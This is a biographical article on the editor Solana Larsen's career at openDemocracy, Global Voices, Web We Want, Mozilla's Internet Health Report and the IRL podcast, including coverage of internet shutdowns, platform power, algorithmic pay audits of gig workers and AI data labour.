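# Solana Larsen: an editor's career from Global Voices to Mozilla and Tech Policy Press

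## openDemocracy and Global Voices, to 2014

Solana Larsen is a Danish-Puerto Rican journalist and editor who lives in Berlin. She has edited publications about the internet and society for more than two decades. In August 2026 she became managing editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy.

Larsen took a BA in communications and sociology at Goldsmiths and an MA in international journalism at City University, both in London, according to *Solana Larsen*, a profile by CCCB Lab, part of a cultural centre in Barcelona. In *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press*, Hendrix (2026) reports that she also worked as a freelance technology reporter for Danish national public radio. He gives no dates, so this work may have come before, during or after her time at openDemocracy, the earliest editing job in her published biographies.

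### openDemocracy

openDemocracy is an online magazine of politics and culture that began publishing in London in 2001. Larsen was an editor there for "nearly five years", in the words of re:publica's *Solana Larsen*, a 2012 speaker biography from the Berlin internet conference. Her next job started in June 2007, so if she moved straight from one to the other she joined around the second half of 2002. By 2005 she was a commissioning editor, finding authors and asking them for articles, and ran the New York office.

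Hendrix credits her with helping to lead the magazine's coverage of some of the first disputes over internet policy: copyright, open source software (programs whose code anyone may inspect and change) and e-democracy (the use of the internet in politics and government). In 2005 the copyright dispute affected openDemocracy's own business. The magazine had put its older articles behind a paywall, at first letting readers choose what to pay and later fixing a price. Many readers subscribed, but in Creative Commons' interview *Open Democracy* (2005), Larsen said the scheme "wasn't really sustainable" and did not fit the magazine's ethos. Subscribers told the editors they paid because they liked openDemocracy, not because they wanted the archive.

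So the editors opened the archive and asked authors to adopt Creative Commons licences, standard terms that let others reuse a work on stated conditions. openDemocracy's default licence allowed anyone to republish an article with credit, but not commercially or in altered form. Larsen and her colleague Becky Hogge emailed about 350 recent contributors. About 160 answered, and 150 of those agreed; Salman Rushdie declined ("Sorry to be old-fashioned"). Hogge told the blog Boing Boing (2005) that the vast majority of those who agreed already knew of the licences, but Larsen told Creative Commons that few of the authors seemed to have heard of them.

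In 2004 Larsen also co-founded The World Speaks, a blog that followed online campaigns about US politics by people outside the United States. The following year she edited Iran Scan 1384, an English-language blog on the Iranian presidential election of June 2005 (1384 in the Iranian calendar), with contributors in Tehran, Toronto, Washington and California. She and the Iranian blogger Hossein Derakhshan introduced it in *Blogging Iran's wired election* (2005), published by openDemocracy. They reported that more than 75,000 people in Iran blogged regularly, and that journalists whose newspapers the judiciary had silenced were finding readers through blogs. The authorities were blocking hundreds of websites, and several of Iran Scan's writers were afraid to travel to Iran.

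Larsen and Derakhshan discussed two candidates by name, Mostafa Moeen and Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, but did not mention Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who won. Their good local sources had not led to a good forecast, but Larsen valued the project for other reasons. In the 2008 Global Voices interview *Blogger of the Week Solana Larsen*, she called it her "major epiphany" about blogging, because Iranian writers had offered more thoughtful angles than the question of whether the United States should invade.

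### Citizen media and Global Voices

Iran Scan 1384 drew on what people had begun to call citizen media, news and commentary published online, then mostly on blogs, by people who were not professional journalists. Few of these writers set out to compete with newspapers. In a 2006 article for Nieman Reports' *Goodbye Gutenberg*, Global Voices founders Rebecca MacKinnon and Ethan Zuckerman gave the example of a 20-year-old student in Bangkok who blogged about gadgets, bands and nights out until the Thai army staged a coup that September. She then went to look at a protest and posted photographs of several dozen journalists crowding around a masked man and his companions. The Associated Press story she linked to reported more than 100 protesters but didn't mention the crowd of reporters. Within days, journalists were quoting her and asking her for more information.

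MacKinnon and Zuckerman were especially interested in "bridge bloggers", who write about their own country for readers elsewhere. MacKinnon had been CNN's bureau chief in Beijing and Tokyo, and Zuckerman had co-founded a volunteer corps that sent technologists to developing countries. Both were fellows at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. On 26 October 2004, MacKinnon published the site's first post, an agenda for a meeting of bloggers, according to Global Voices (2014). At the meeting that December, participants agreed on a shared wiki, a chat channel and a page collecting one another's blogs, MacKinnon recalled for Global Voices (2009), but they made no plan for an organisation. In the following weeks, some of them wrote a manifesto committing the group to free speech, including "the right to listen".

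Global Voices had 800 visits in its first four weeks; a year later, 300,000 people were reading it each month and six regional editors were running it, according to Hogge (2005) in *Global voices*. By late 2006, ten part-time editors and about 60 volunteer authors were covering citizen media outside North America and Western Europe. The news agency Reuters provided core funding for the first three years. Other branches formed around the newsroom: Lingua for translation, Global Voices Advocacy (later Advox) for free expression online, and Rising Voices, which gives training and small grants to communities new to publishing.

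Larsen had wanted to join Global Voices since it began. Its editors had linked to Iran Scan 1384, and MacKinnon had helped her find bloggers in Venezuela before she covered the World Social Forum there. In April 2007 the site advertised for a co-managing editor, with applications due by 4 May, according to Global Voices' *Latest posts by Georgia Popplewell from April, 2007* (2007). Larsen started in June, so this was very probably the job she got.

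In February 2008, Georgia Popplewell, a Caribbean blogger who had been managing editor, became managing director and began running the community day to day. Ivan Sigal, who had worked for the media development organisation Internews, joined that August as executive director, responsible for strategy, partnerships and fundraising (Global Voices, 2008). That left Larsen with the editorial side. She worked mostly from home in Brooklyn and said she sent "billions of emails every day".

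### From a local blog to a published story

A Global Voices story about Madagascar's 2009 coup would have started with a volunteer who read Malagasy blogs and noticed what people there were arguing about. The volunteer would have proposed a post to the region's part-time editor, who was usually a respected blogger from the same part of the world. A typical post opened with a couple of paragraphs of background, often taken from news reports, then quoted and linked to several bloggers who disagreed with one another. *Lokman Tsui on hospitality, journalism and Global Voices* (Zuckerman, 2009) uses coverage of Madagascar to illustrate this form. The volunteer or an editor translated the quotations into English where necessary. After the regional editor checked the draft, it went online with country and topic labels, under a licence that let anyone republish it with credit.

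Then the translators took over. Lingua had begun when Taiwanese readers started putting posts into Chinese on their own initiative, and each language had its own site. Translators chose what interested them, and on most sites an editor reviewed the result. FLOSS Manuals' *Open Translation Tools* (2009) describes the mechanics: the translator entered the web address of the original, the software recorded the link between the two versions, and the translation carried the names of both author and translator. The hard part was context. Zuckerman (2008), in *Chris Salzberg on Global Voices*, passes on the case of a Malagasy translator who had no familiar term for female genital excision and settled on "circumcision of young girls". By then more volunteers were translating posts than writing them. (They later translated Mozilla's Internet Health Report, which Larsen went on to edit.)

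At first, stories could only be translated from English, and some members saw this as Anglocentrism. In 2009 the technical director began rebuilding the software so that a story could start on any of the sites. The following year, community members meeting in Santiago agreed to let authors write first in other languages, which Global Voices calls decentralized publishing.

The managing editor's role at Global Voices differed from that of editors in a conventional newsroom, who commission stories, choose the angle and drop what they think is not news. Larsen wrote in 2010 that Global Voices "rarely" turned down a story, and that she trusted her Chinese colleagues to tell her why something mattered. Filip Noubel, who later held the same post, describes the job similarly in an Edgeryders interview, *Global Voices*. He asked regional editors what they wanted to write about, then discussed sources,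 danger, length and angle with them. He insisted most on context, because people reading a story from Myanmar in Russian might know nothing about the country.

This did not end selection, because if editors accept nearly everything, what appears depends on who volunteers. Global Voices' later guide for editors says that some regions have few bloggers and that some editors struggle to recruit. Standards were also a worry. Hogge, reporting on the group's 2005 conference for openDemocracy, doubted that diversity and transparency would be enough once people treated the site as a news source. MacKinnon thought Global Voices was not a journalistic organisation, partly because it had no method of fact-checking. Zuckerman disagreed somewhat, saying that it "frequently commits acts of journalism".

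### Should local voices supply foreign news?

Larsen went further than either founder in her essay *Should Local Voices Bring Us Foreign News?*, published on 7 September 2010 in Nieman Reports, Harvard's journalism magazine. A few years earlier, she had told a conference in Los Angeles that there would soon be no foreign correspondents. People in the audience called her naïve and irresponsible, but Richard Sambrook, then director of global news at the BBC, stood up and agreed with her.

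Larsen's first argument is that a reporter who flies into a country unable to read its newspapers will not do better than a journalist who lives there, and may miss whole sides of a story. Coverage of Iran's "Twitter revolution" hardly mentioned the many bloggers who wrote in Persian in support of Ahmadinejad, though their writing was a critical part of events. Correspondents also have to connect foreign events to readers at home, and this need affects which stories they can sell. Foreign coverage was shrinking in any case, so Larsen saw little alternative to drawing on a much larger pool of local reporters.

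The position is milder than the Los Angeles prediction. She held that close knowledge of a language or culture is "perhaps even more important than intimate knowledge of the audience". But she did not want citizen journalists to replace correspondents, still believed in professional journalism, and accepted that a person's birthplace does not determine what they know.

Zuckerman attacked that ranking in his reply, part of Nieman Reports' *Reporting From Faraway Places*. He expected plenty of good reporting from Madagascar or Malaysia, but thought attention was scarce. The best correspondents, he said, were "masters at leading their audiences to a story" they might otherwise have ignored. Readers came to Global Voices for the Haitian earthquake and the Iranian protests, which were already large stories, and showed far less interest in the coup in Madagascar. He had already said a year earlier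 that the site was making no measurable progress in changing what large news organisations covered.

Larsen had cited coverage of the same coup as a success, because Global Voices had helped international journalists reach Malagasy bloggers when much of the coverage echoed the French foreign ministry. Local voices can therefore reach the public through news organisations that already have an audience. Their tone may also help. Larsen felt close to bloggers who wrote about rain, traffic or a meeting with a suitor, and seldom felt that closeness when reading reporters embedded with armies. But both approaches depend on somebody already looking, whether an editor with space for Madagascar or a reader who has clicked on the post. Neither writer gave readership figures for individual stories. On the evidence they did offer, Zuckerman is more convincing about attention and Larsen about what correspondents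 miss.

### From blogs to social networks

By 2010 Global Voices had more than 300 volunteers, compared with about 100 authors two years earlier, and the material they read was changing. In November 2008 Larsen had covered a dispute from the age of blogs, in which Danish newspaper publishers infuriated blogging journalists by wanting websites to link only to their front pages (Global Voices, *Latest posts by Solana Larsen from November, 2008*, 2008). By 2014 she was writing about four Saudi princesses who used Twitter to say that they had been held against their will for 13 years (Global Voices, *Latest posts by Solana Larsen*). She also published GV Face, a series of video conversations in which contributors discussed events such as the protests in Ukraine, Venezuela and Taiwan. Early that year Global Voices opened a "Good News" section for stories about solutions, which Larsen introduced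 by asking readers whether so much injustice and suffering put them off. The section looks like an attempt to address the problem Zuckerman had raised.

Censorship was a constant subject, and it affected people Larsen worked with. Derakhshan, her 2005 co-author, had been in prison in Iran for more than a year by the end of 2009. The Tunisian authorities arrested Slim Amamou, a blogger and Global Voices contributor, on 6 January 2011, and Global Voices' *Stories from January, 2011* (2011) shows that the advocacy site reported it the same day. Popplewell recalled in an interview with Lyndersay, *Georgia's 16 years managing Global Voices*, that four of the Zone9 bloggers in Ethiopia, whose case the organisation followed and campaigned on, were also members. CCCB Lab describes Global Voices as among the first groups to draw attention to such arrests worldwide. Larsen shares the credit with the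 advocacy section, which had its own director.

The community met in person every couple of years, and many of its large decisions came out of those meetings. In 2012 it met in Nairobi. Larsen wrote for Global Voices that about 160 authors, editors and translators met privately for three days, and that 300 people then attended two days of public discussions and workshops on citizen media movements. An academic workshop ran alongside for the first time.

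Sahar Habib Ghazi became deputy editor in June of that year. She had helped launch the Pakistani television channel DawnNews and had reported for the New York Times. At Global Voices she developed style guides, wrote down editorial procedures that had often been informal, and built up a team of sub-editors, who read posts before publication. Global Voices later described them as checking that every fact links to a credible source and that readers anywhere can follow the context. These checks partly addressed the lack of a fact-checking method, which MacKinnon had once pointed out. They also gave central editors more say over how a story read, while the choice of subject stayed with the regions.

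Larsen stepped down at the end of May 2014, after seven years, and Ghazi succeeded her. She told the community by email that leaving then was "best both for me and Global Voices". She stayed on for special projects and to represent the organisation at conferences, and Global Voices welcomed her as a volunteer contributor.

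## Digital rights campaigns and the Internet Health Report, 2015 to 2021

By October 2015 Larsen was writing for Web We Want, the internet rights project of the World Wide Web Foundation, founded by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee. After mostly editing other people's explanations of their countries at Global Voices, she now wrote her own explanations in a newsletter that covered one topic at a time "in 3 minutes or less". Web We Want's *All Stories By Solana Larsen* includes an issue on algorithms from November 2015, followed by issues on smartphones, ad blockers and safe online dating.

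### Web We Want and FASTAfrica

Larsen's June 2016 newsletter for Web We Want covered zero-rating, in which a mobile operator lets customers use certain services without paying for the data. Nearly half of the world's mobile operators offered some form of it, and Facebook's Free Basics was one of the best-known examples. Larsen accepted that free data helped people with little money go online. But she objected that giving away only parts of the web lets companies decide what people do there, when many already thought that Facebook was the internet. She cited a survey of 8,000 mobile internet users in eight countries, in which only one in ten had used zero-rating to go online for the first time. That weakens the claim that zero-rating brings new people online, although one in ten is still a significant share.

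She left open whether zero-rating could coexist with net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all content equally, and did not ask for a ban. She told readers to download Free Basics before forming an opinion.

Larsen also belonged to the small team that led FASTAfrica, according to CCCB Lab. The campaign demanded fast, affordable, safe and transparent internet, and more than 60 representatives of African groups helped plan it. Web We Want's *30 Organisations in 19 Countries Receive Grants For FASTAfrica Actions* (2016) reports that the Web Foundation received over 90 applications for small grants for a week of action from 1 to 7 May 2016, and chose 30 organisations in 19 countries. Disrupt Africa's *Web Foundation launches FASTAfrica campaign* (2016) gives the number of organisations as 29, perhaps because Web We Want had listed one Zimbabwean group by mistake. A Nigerian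 women's organisation planned a rally and two radio phone-ins, one of them in a local language. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mesh Bukavu planned to teach 30 students to use a free community wireless network and to pass on what they had learned.

In "Who Saved The Web?", an essay for CCCB Lab that Web We Want republished in August 2016, Larsen compared the web to an ocean that industry had polluted. She wrote that around 75% of about a billion websites were inactive and that people rarely visited most of the others. Advertising companies tracked readers, search engines favoured sites that were already popular, and free apps kept people inside "walled gardens". She argued that, as with the environment, people had to trace the damage to its source, teach others what they stood to lose, and work on regulation.

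Berners-Lee wanted a "Magna Carta for the Web", and researchers at Harvard's Berkman Center had compared 30 similar efforts, finding that the rights included most often were freedom of expression, privacy and access to the internet. Larsen thought a charter would help but that much more had to happen. She wanted democracies to drop their double standards on surveillance and consumer organisations to fight for data security. She also wanted clear explanations of the algorithms that affect people in banking, in online news and on Facebook. She concluded that everyone had "a civic duty to protect the Web". The weakness of this position is that it spreads responsibility so widely that no one in particular is accountable if nothing changes.

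### Internet health and the 2017 prototype

The last article in Web We Want's list of Larsen's work is from September 2016. On 19 January 2017, the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a prototype of its Internet Health Report, with Larsen as editor.

Mark Surman, the foundation's executive director, also took the environmental movement as his model. In his launch essay, he wrote that environmentalists in the 1960s had to teach a public that didn't know the planet was at risk about "nerdy topics" such as the ozone layer. He wanted a similar movement for the internet. He thought the need was growing because connected devices, autonomous systems and AI would create a world in which people lived inside computers rather than simply using them.

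Mozilla judged the internet as an ecosystem that can be good or bad for the people who depend on it, and called this "internet health." It divided internet health into five issues: privacy and security (whether the internet is safe), openness (whether anyone can build and publish things on it without asking permission), digital inclusion (who is welcome online), web literacy (who can succeed there), and decentralization (who controls the internet).

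For each issue, the prototype offered data, stories, an account of what was healthy and unhealthy, and a short "prognosis". Mozilla had taken the data from existing sources. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Internet Is Sick*, the data included a count of 56 government internet shutdowns in 2016, and Surman hoped to commission new research later, for instance on who benefits most from online advertising. Mozilla numbered the prototype 0.1 and called it "open source", meaning that readers could help change it. They could annotate the web pages or write to Larsen, and in *Announcing the Internet Health Report* (2017) Mozilla asked them specific questions, including who was missing from the conversation.

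The Mozilla Foundation later reported over 400 comments and emails, coverage in more than 120 publications, and more than half a million visitors to the website in the first month. The foundation hoped that "Internet health" might one day be as common a term as "global warming".

### Readers' objections

Many of the comments on the prototype's Mozilla web page were friendly, but several readers rejected the project outright. One, writing from what they called a Third World country, found it "too politicised" and just wanted a browser that didn't crash. Another said the definition of health was political from the start, that documenting it was not Mozilla's job, and that the attempt was reason enough to abandon Mozilla. In its summary of the feedback, the foundation reported that nearly everyone had been positive about the concept and goal, and did not answer these objections. The only direct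 reply came from another reader, who argued that an unhealthy internet simply meant one where something prevented ordinary people from using it freely.

A different commenter held that the health of the internet "is related to its technical characteristics only". The term had been used in this sense before; a reader told Surman that a web page also called "Internet Health Report" had for many years tracked delays and lost data on the main American networks. Mozilla never addressed the objection directly, but its 2018 overview described internet health as "not just a technical issue, but a human one", which states the opposite view without arguing for it. The commenter's own example is a better argument against the objection. The commenter wrote that cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, had become an official standard for the sake of online shopping. If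 commercial demands shape the technical characteristics, it is difficult to assess one without the other.

Quite a few readers had objected that the prototype treated the dominance of English as negative. Mozilla did not withdraw the judgment, but conceded that it had to explain better why languages matter. It also acknowledged complaints that the "prognosis" sections were unclear, but did not say what they had been meant to convey. The 2018 edition introduced each issue with a plain question, such as "Is it safe?", and its overview named some things that were getting better and some that were getting worse.

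Ellery Biddle, then advocacy director at Global Voices, welcomed the attempt to connect issues that campaigners usually treated separately, but told MIT Technology Review that Mozilla sometimes compared the present with an idealized early web. Surman had described app stores and social networks as gatekeepers that prevented competition. Biddle replied that they had also helped millions of people get online by giving them easy, safe places to communicate. Surman agreed that nobody could bring the early web back, but defended using it as a standard for comparison. Biddle seems to have made the stronger case, and the 2018 edition, to which she contributed, acknowledged that without the big companies there would be "less information, less speed, less efficiency".

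### Choosing what to measure

In Mozilla's *How would you measure the health of the Internet?* (2017), Larsen invited readers to propose and vote on indicators until 16 June. Research advisers would then help choose 10 to 20 of them. More than 800 people took part. The Mozilla Foundation published the resulting list of almost 30 topics in *Here's how we'll measure internet health*, and the editors intended to return to them every year. They had judged each topic by whether it was worth measuring, whether anyone could measure it, and whether reliable data existed.

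The editors admitted that the tests made it difficult to cover disinformation and hate speech, which were among the subjects people felt most strongly about but are hard to measure, especially across countries and platforms. Leaving them out would have made the publication look irrelevant in 2017, so the editors planned to cover them with qualitative sources. Many of the topics they chose, such as "Internet governance", also had no obvious metric. This helps explain why the Internet Health Report was mainly journalism with charts. It never became an index, and the 2019 edition described itself as "neither a country-level index nor a doomsday clock".

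The team took most of its numbers from organisations that already collected them. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted internet shutdowns, while Ranking Digital Rights scored companies on how much they disclosed about their policies. Some data came from Firefox.

### The 2018 edition

Mozilla published the first full edition of the Internet Health Report on 10 April 2018, as US lawmakers were preparing to question Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Larsen edited the report, Kasia Odrozek managed the project, and Jairus Khan coordinated outreach. Global Voices translated the report into French, Spanish and German.

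Mozilla's *Internet Health Report 2018* (2018) had several encouraging findings, including that nearly 70% of the pages Firefox users loaded were encrypted, up from 50% at the beginning of 2017. This was partly because a nonprofit project called Let's Encrypt had made encryption free and easy for website owners. But the report also found that Google and Facebook took 84% of digital advertising revenue outside China, and Access Now had counted at least 104 internet shutdowns in 20 countries in 2017. That count left out shutdowns continuing from the previous year, including one that had kept millions of people in a tribal region of Pakistan offline since 2016. It was therefore a better measure of how often governments cut connections than of how many people were offline, or for how long.

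The edition also introduced "spotlights", long articles on insecure connected devices, the size of the biggest technology companies, and "fake news". Surman recalled in Mozilla's *A Scandal, a Napkin and the Health of the Internet* (2018) that the team argued for weeks over the angle of the "fake news" article, until they realised that the aspects they each favoured were all part of the same story. He wrote it on a napkin as a sum in which data collection, precisely targeted ads, bots, Facebook's dominance in news and poor web literacy added up to "fuel for fraud and abuse".

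Larsen gave a shorter version in an article for the LSE business blog, where she blamed misinformation on the internet's advertising business, because outrageous content attracts clicks and clicks earn money. This explains the teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles who made money from websites about Donald Trump, but it is less convincing as an account of disinformation in general. The spotlight's main source, the Macedonian campaigner Filip Stojanovski, blamed decades of government propaganda that began long before the internet, and the spotlight itself warned against blaming technology for social and economic conditions.

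In the same article, Larsen wrote that companies were selling AI to mass markets without understanding the risks, and that an algorithm meant to help the police could instead discriminate against African Americans. A few companies, such as Google, Facebook and Baidu, controlled most AI because it needed vast amounts of money and training data. She suggested making training datasets open source to help smaller companies, and called for watchdogs and strict regulation against discrimination. Open datasets would solve only half of the problem she described, since a start-up would still need the money.

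Larsen expressed her view of the internet most clearly in her launch essay for the Mozilla Foundation (2018). A friend who had seen a preview wanted to share it with parents at her children's school, where pupils were passing around extreme pornographic videos. Larsen was glad that such conversations had moved beyond experts, but feared that people who knew the internet mainly from bad headlines would become paralysed or support "shortsighted regulations with unintended consequences". She worried about surveillance, harassment, the commercialisation of "every inch" of a global public resource, and both too much and too little regulation. She also worried that people would lose faith in something that had done so much for education and the exchange of ideas. "There's so much goodness we tend to take for granted," she wrote. She thought giving up was "really not an option" and that improving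 the internet was a job for everyone.

Larsen worried about both too much regulation and too little. Her examples in the LSE article suggest that she fairly consistently wanted rules that limited what companies could do with data and algorithms, and distrusted rules that gave governments or companies more power over what people say to each other. She welcomed Europe's new data protection rules and a New York City law on scrutinising the algorithms behind public services. She opposed laws that weakened encryption, because criminals would exploit the same weaknesses. She also criticised a German law that fined social networks for failing to remove unlawful posts, because it left companies to decide what counted as hate speech.

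One industry analyst told TechNewsWorld that he hoped the Internet Health Report would succeed but wondered how many people beyond the Mozilla community were paying attention. Another suggested that Mozilla was jumping on "the ethics bandwagon" as governments considered regulating the internet. Mozilla called the report "independent", but the report criticised Google's dominance while the foundation's subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, made a browser that competed with Google's. That is a reason to check the source of each figure, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

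### The 2019 edition

Stefan Baack joined as data and research analyst and Eeva Moore as editorial assistant for the April 2019 edition, to which more than 200 experts contributed. According to Mozilla's *It's Complicated* (2019), over half of humanity was online, and France had fined Google €50 million under the European data protection rules that Larsen had welcomed a year earlier. There were 188 documented internet shutdowns in 2018. If the counts in the three editions are comparable, shutdowns had more than tripled in two years, although some of the increase may come from better documentation. Governments had also begun to slow connections so much that a single tweet took hours to load, which made it easier to deny responsibility.

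AI now had its own spotlight, "Let's ask more of AI". It began with Stefania Druga, a researcher who taught children to train simple AI programs and had studied how 450 children in seven countries dealt with connected toys and home assistants. She found that children who gather the data themselves can understand that a machine's abilities depend on the data people give it. The spotlight proposed that adults needed the same understanding, then turned to companies, several of which had set up ethics boards. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called these boards "ethics theater" because she saw no evidence that they could veto a product. Google dissolved an ethics board that April after protests over who had been asked to join.

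Most of the spotlight's examples were systems already in use or on trial: YouTube's recommendations, an AI lie detector at European borders, and software that influenced who stayed in prison in the United States. The spotlight called for people to ask "should we do this? Does it even work?" before installing such systems. These are good questions partly because they apply to crude systems as much as advanced ones. The spotlight was vaguer about who should have the power to reject a system, and ended by encouraging everyone to learn more about AI.

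Another spotlight answered that problem more concretely, describing how blind people in the United States had campaigned for years to make Amazon's Kindle work with screen readers, which read text aloud. Amazon reached an understanding with them after New York City's schools, which had more leverage than individual buyers, delayed a vote on a $30 million contract for e-books. Meghan McDermott, a Mozilla fellow, borrowed the format for a New York City Internet Health Report.

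Readers' comments had also changed the format. People tended to respond with personal reflections whatever Mozilla asked, so the editors now put a question under each article to encourage more, as they explained in Mozilla's *README*. Readers could also save articles to a reading list and share it. Later that year the German academic publisher transcript approached Mozilla and published the whole edition as an open access book, with a free download and a paperback for sale. The Mozilla Foundation's *Library shelves, get ready* notes that many readers had asked for a printable version, and that university classes were already using the online one for writing assignments.

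### The 2020 edition

The fourth edition appeared on 11 January 2021 and covered the first year of the pandemic. Larsen remained editor, Moore managed the project, and Odrozek had become director of Mozilla Insights, the foundation team that now produced the report. The team replaced the dozens of articles under five headings with a short essay on the year, a slideshow of data, three spotlights, and 100 healthy and 100 unhealthy moments of 2020 that people in more than 40 countries had suggested. The five issues remained as a guide but no longer determined the structure.

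In the Mozilla Foundation's *Race, Labor, Power*, Larsen said it had "never been more apparent that human health depends on internet health". Billions of people had worked, studied and met online, while nearly half of the world's population still had no basic access. An internet shutdown had been under way somewhere on every day of the year. This measure is not comparable with the earlier series, because a single long shutdown could account for all 366 days. Seven companies, five American and two Chinese, "predominantly controlled" the internet. The previous edition's launch post had put the number at eight, so the count depended on a judgment about which companies were dominant.

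By this time all three spotlights involved AI. They covered racial bias in data and software, the algorithms that manage gig workers, and the secrecy of the big platforms. On platform secrecy, Mozilla reported that algorithms recommended up to 70% of the videos people watched on YouTube, and that this spread misinformation and radicalised viewers. The figure shows how much influence the recommendations had, but not how many of the recommended videos were false or extreme, which outsiders could hardly find out while YouTube kept its methods secret.

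The essay on the year in Mozilla's *Internet Health Report 2020* (2021) repeated Larsen's position from 2018 that governments should regulate, "but not over regulate". It also called for more scrutiny of corporate AI research, its energy use and the people who labelled its data. In September 2021 the Insights team released *Sounds of Mozilla's 2020 Internet Health Report*, recordings of colleagues reading the essay and a spotlight aloud. The next edition, in 2022, was entirely about AI and included a podcast.

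## The AI report and the IRL podcast, 2022 to 2023

Mozilla published the fifth Internet Health Report on 18 July 2022. It was the first annual edition about a single subject, AI, and much of it was a podcast.

### Why AI, and why a podcast

Larsen explained the choice of subject in Practical AI's *AI IRL & Mozilla's Internet Health Report*, an August 2022 interview on a podcast for people who work with AI. Earlier editions had covered subjects from undersea cables to codes of conduct in open source communities. She said that the things that did the internet most harm now appeared "magnified or amplified" in AI, and that much about AI was still changing, so what people did next could make a difference. Mozilla (2022) put more emphasis on power in its introduction to the edition, saying that a few powerful organisations were gaining more control over AI, as they had over the internet, and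 were deciding who profited from it and what people used it for.

The podcast was IRL, short for "Online Life is Real Life", which Mozilla had launched in 2017. Veronica Belmont hosted its first three seasons and Manoush Zomorodi the next two. Mozilla's *Listen to the Trailer* says the staff had hoped "for years" to do a joint project, because the podcast and the Internet Health Report both told stories about how online life affects the rest of life. Mozilla wanted to put the voices of AI builders and policymakers at the centre and to reach the same groups as listeners. Bridget Todd, the new host, had a wider audience in mind. She told Practical AI that many people think AI has nothing to do with them, and that the stories were meant to change their minds.

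More than 150 people contributed ideas over many months. IRL's sixth season had five episodes, released every two weeks. They featured 19 people in a dozen countries, although Mozilla's press release, *AI in Real Life* (2022), gives the number of contributors as 20.

Larsen was the editor. Todd, who also makes the podcast *There Are No Girls on the Internet*, had been communications director of the gender-justice group UltraViolet. J. Bob Alotta, a Mozilla Foundation vice president, was executive producer, and Neha Ravella was project manager. Moore, Baack and Odrozek stayed on from earlier editions. An outside company, Pacific Content, helped with research and writing and managed production and sound. Todd said the team chose the stories together, and that the ones that "resonated the most" centred on a person's experience.

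### Who has power over AI?

The website that accompanied the podcast presented research about who has power over AI. Larsen said the episodes were about what people could do. The team made charts from other people's findings and an earlier Mozilla study of YouTube, and did no new research for the site.

Researchers compare models by testing them on standard datasets called benchmarks. Mozilla (2022) reported that more than half of the datasets used as benchmarks in over 26,000 papers came from just 12 institutions and companies in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong. The figure comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch and colleagues, who counted how often researchers used each dataset, so a few very popular datasets strongly affect it. Where a dataset was made is also only a rough guide to its contents. The editors added that many popular datasets consist of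 material scraped from the internet, which is disproportionately English, American and white. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark and still fail people who hardly appear in it. The season's last episode used skin cancer as an example and featured Avery Smith, an American engineer building systems to detect it on Black skin.

Another finding was that about 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States, but only 13% of moderation hours in 2020 went to labelling and deleting misinformation in other countries. India alone had more Facebook users than any other country. These figures are strong evidence of unequal attention, though they don't show how much false material moderators missed.

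The YouTube figure is weaker. In Mozilla's study, 71% of the videos that volunteers regretted watching had come from the site's recommendations. But the 2020 edition had attributed up to 70% of all viewing to recommendations, so the 71% by itself shows little more than how people usually find videos on YouTube.

### Auditing the boss

The compilation also included an estimate that 40% of gig workers earned less than the minimum hourly wage in their countries. The second episode of the season, Mozilla's *When an Algorithm Is Your Boss* (2022), began with a group of gig workers at a May Day demonstration in Quito. José Gonzalez had delivered food for three years through a big international app. He never knew how much he would earn in a day, and he could lose working hours, with no way to appeal, if a customer or dispatcher complained. Eduardo Meneses, of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks,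 described an app that suspended couriers for two days if a delivery took more than 50 minutes.

When the episode came out, Meneses was working with a couriers' association and researchers at the university FLACSO on a plan to audit the apps from the outside. Their own open source app would record how far couriers travelled and how much they were paid for it. With enough records, the researchers could infer the pay rules and compare them with what the company said.

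Dan Calacci, a PhD student at the MIT Media Lab, had already done something similar in the United States. In the summer of 2020 the delivery company Shipt replaced a pay formula that workers could check with one they couldn't. Workers sent screenshots of their pay to a tool Calacci helped build, which inferred which formula Shipt had used and showed each worker how their pay had changed. The pooled results from hundreds of people showed a significant pay cut for 41% of workers.

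The contributors had volunteered, and those who suspected a cut may have been more likely to take part, so the 41% figure should not be applied to all Shipt workers. The other 59% had no significant cut. But Shipt claimed that the new formula was fair, and the results were evidence against that from workers who could not see the formula and who, individually, would have known only that a particular week had gone badly.

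Calacci acknowledged that workers were used to the "buttery smooth" apps of billion-dollar companies, while an independent developer struggled even to organise a test. Aída Ponce Del Castillo, a lawyer at the European Trade Union Institute, said workers faced an earlier obstacle, because they may not even know that there is an algorithm. She contrasted this with a cigarette, which anyone can cut open to analyse the tobacco. She had hoped that the European Union's AI Act would give workers new rights, and was disappointed that the draft only regulated products. She preferred a separate proposal on platform work, which would treat many gig workers as employees and let them contest automated decisions.

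Both became law in 2024. The platform work directive is somewhat weaker than she described, because it only presumes that a worker is an employee in certain circumstances, and the company can try to prove otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Larsen was already interested in workers' control of their own data. Mozilla's *Library* lists her among those who produced a 2020 study of seven ways to govern data differently. It also credits her with *When Content Moderation Hurts*, a set of six stories from the same month. An episode in the next season would cover content moderators.

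### People over profit

OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the 2022 edition. By the time season 7 of IRL began on 10 October 2023, listeners already had opinions about generative AI. Todd hosted again and Larsen edited. The theme was builders who put people before profit, which Alotta described as challenging "the norm of profit first".

The second episode, *The Humans in the Machine*, was about the people who prepare data for AI. It opened with 150 content moderators voting to form a union at a Nairobi hotel on 1 May 2023. Richard Mathenge had led a team at the outsourcing company Sama and later realised that the team's work was for ChatGPT. The team read and labelled sexually violent text for hours on end so that the chatbot would learn not to produce it. He asked for psychiatric help for his colleagues and said that Sama did not do enough. Junior workers earned less than $2 an hour,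 while Sama charged OpenAI six to nine times as much. Mathenge wanted AI companies to deal with workers directly instead of through middlemen.

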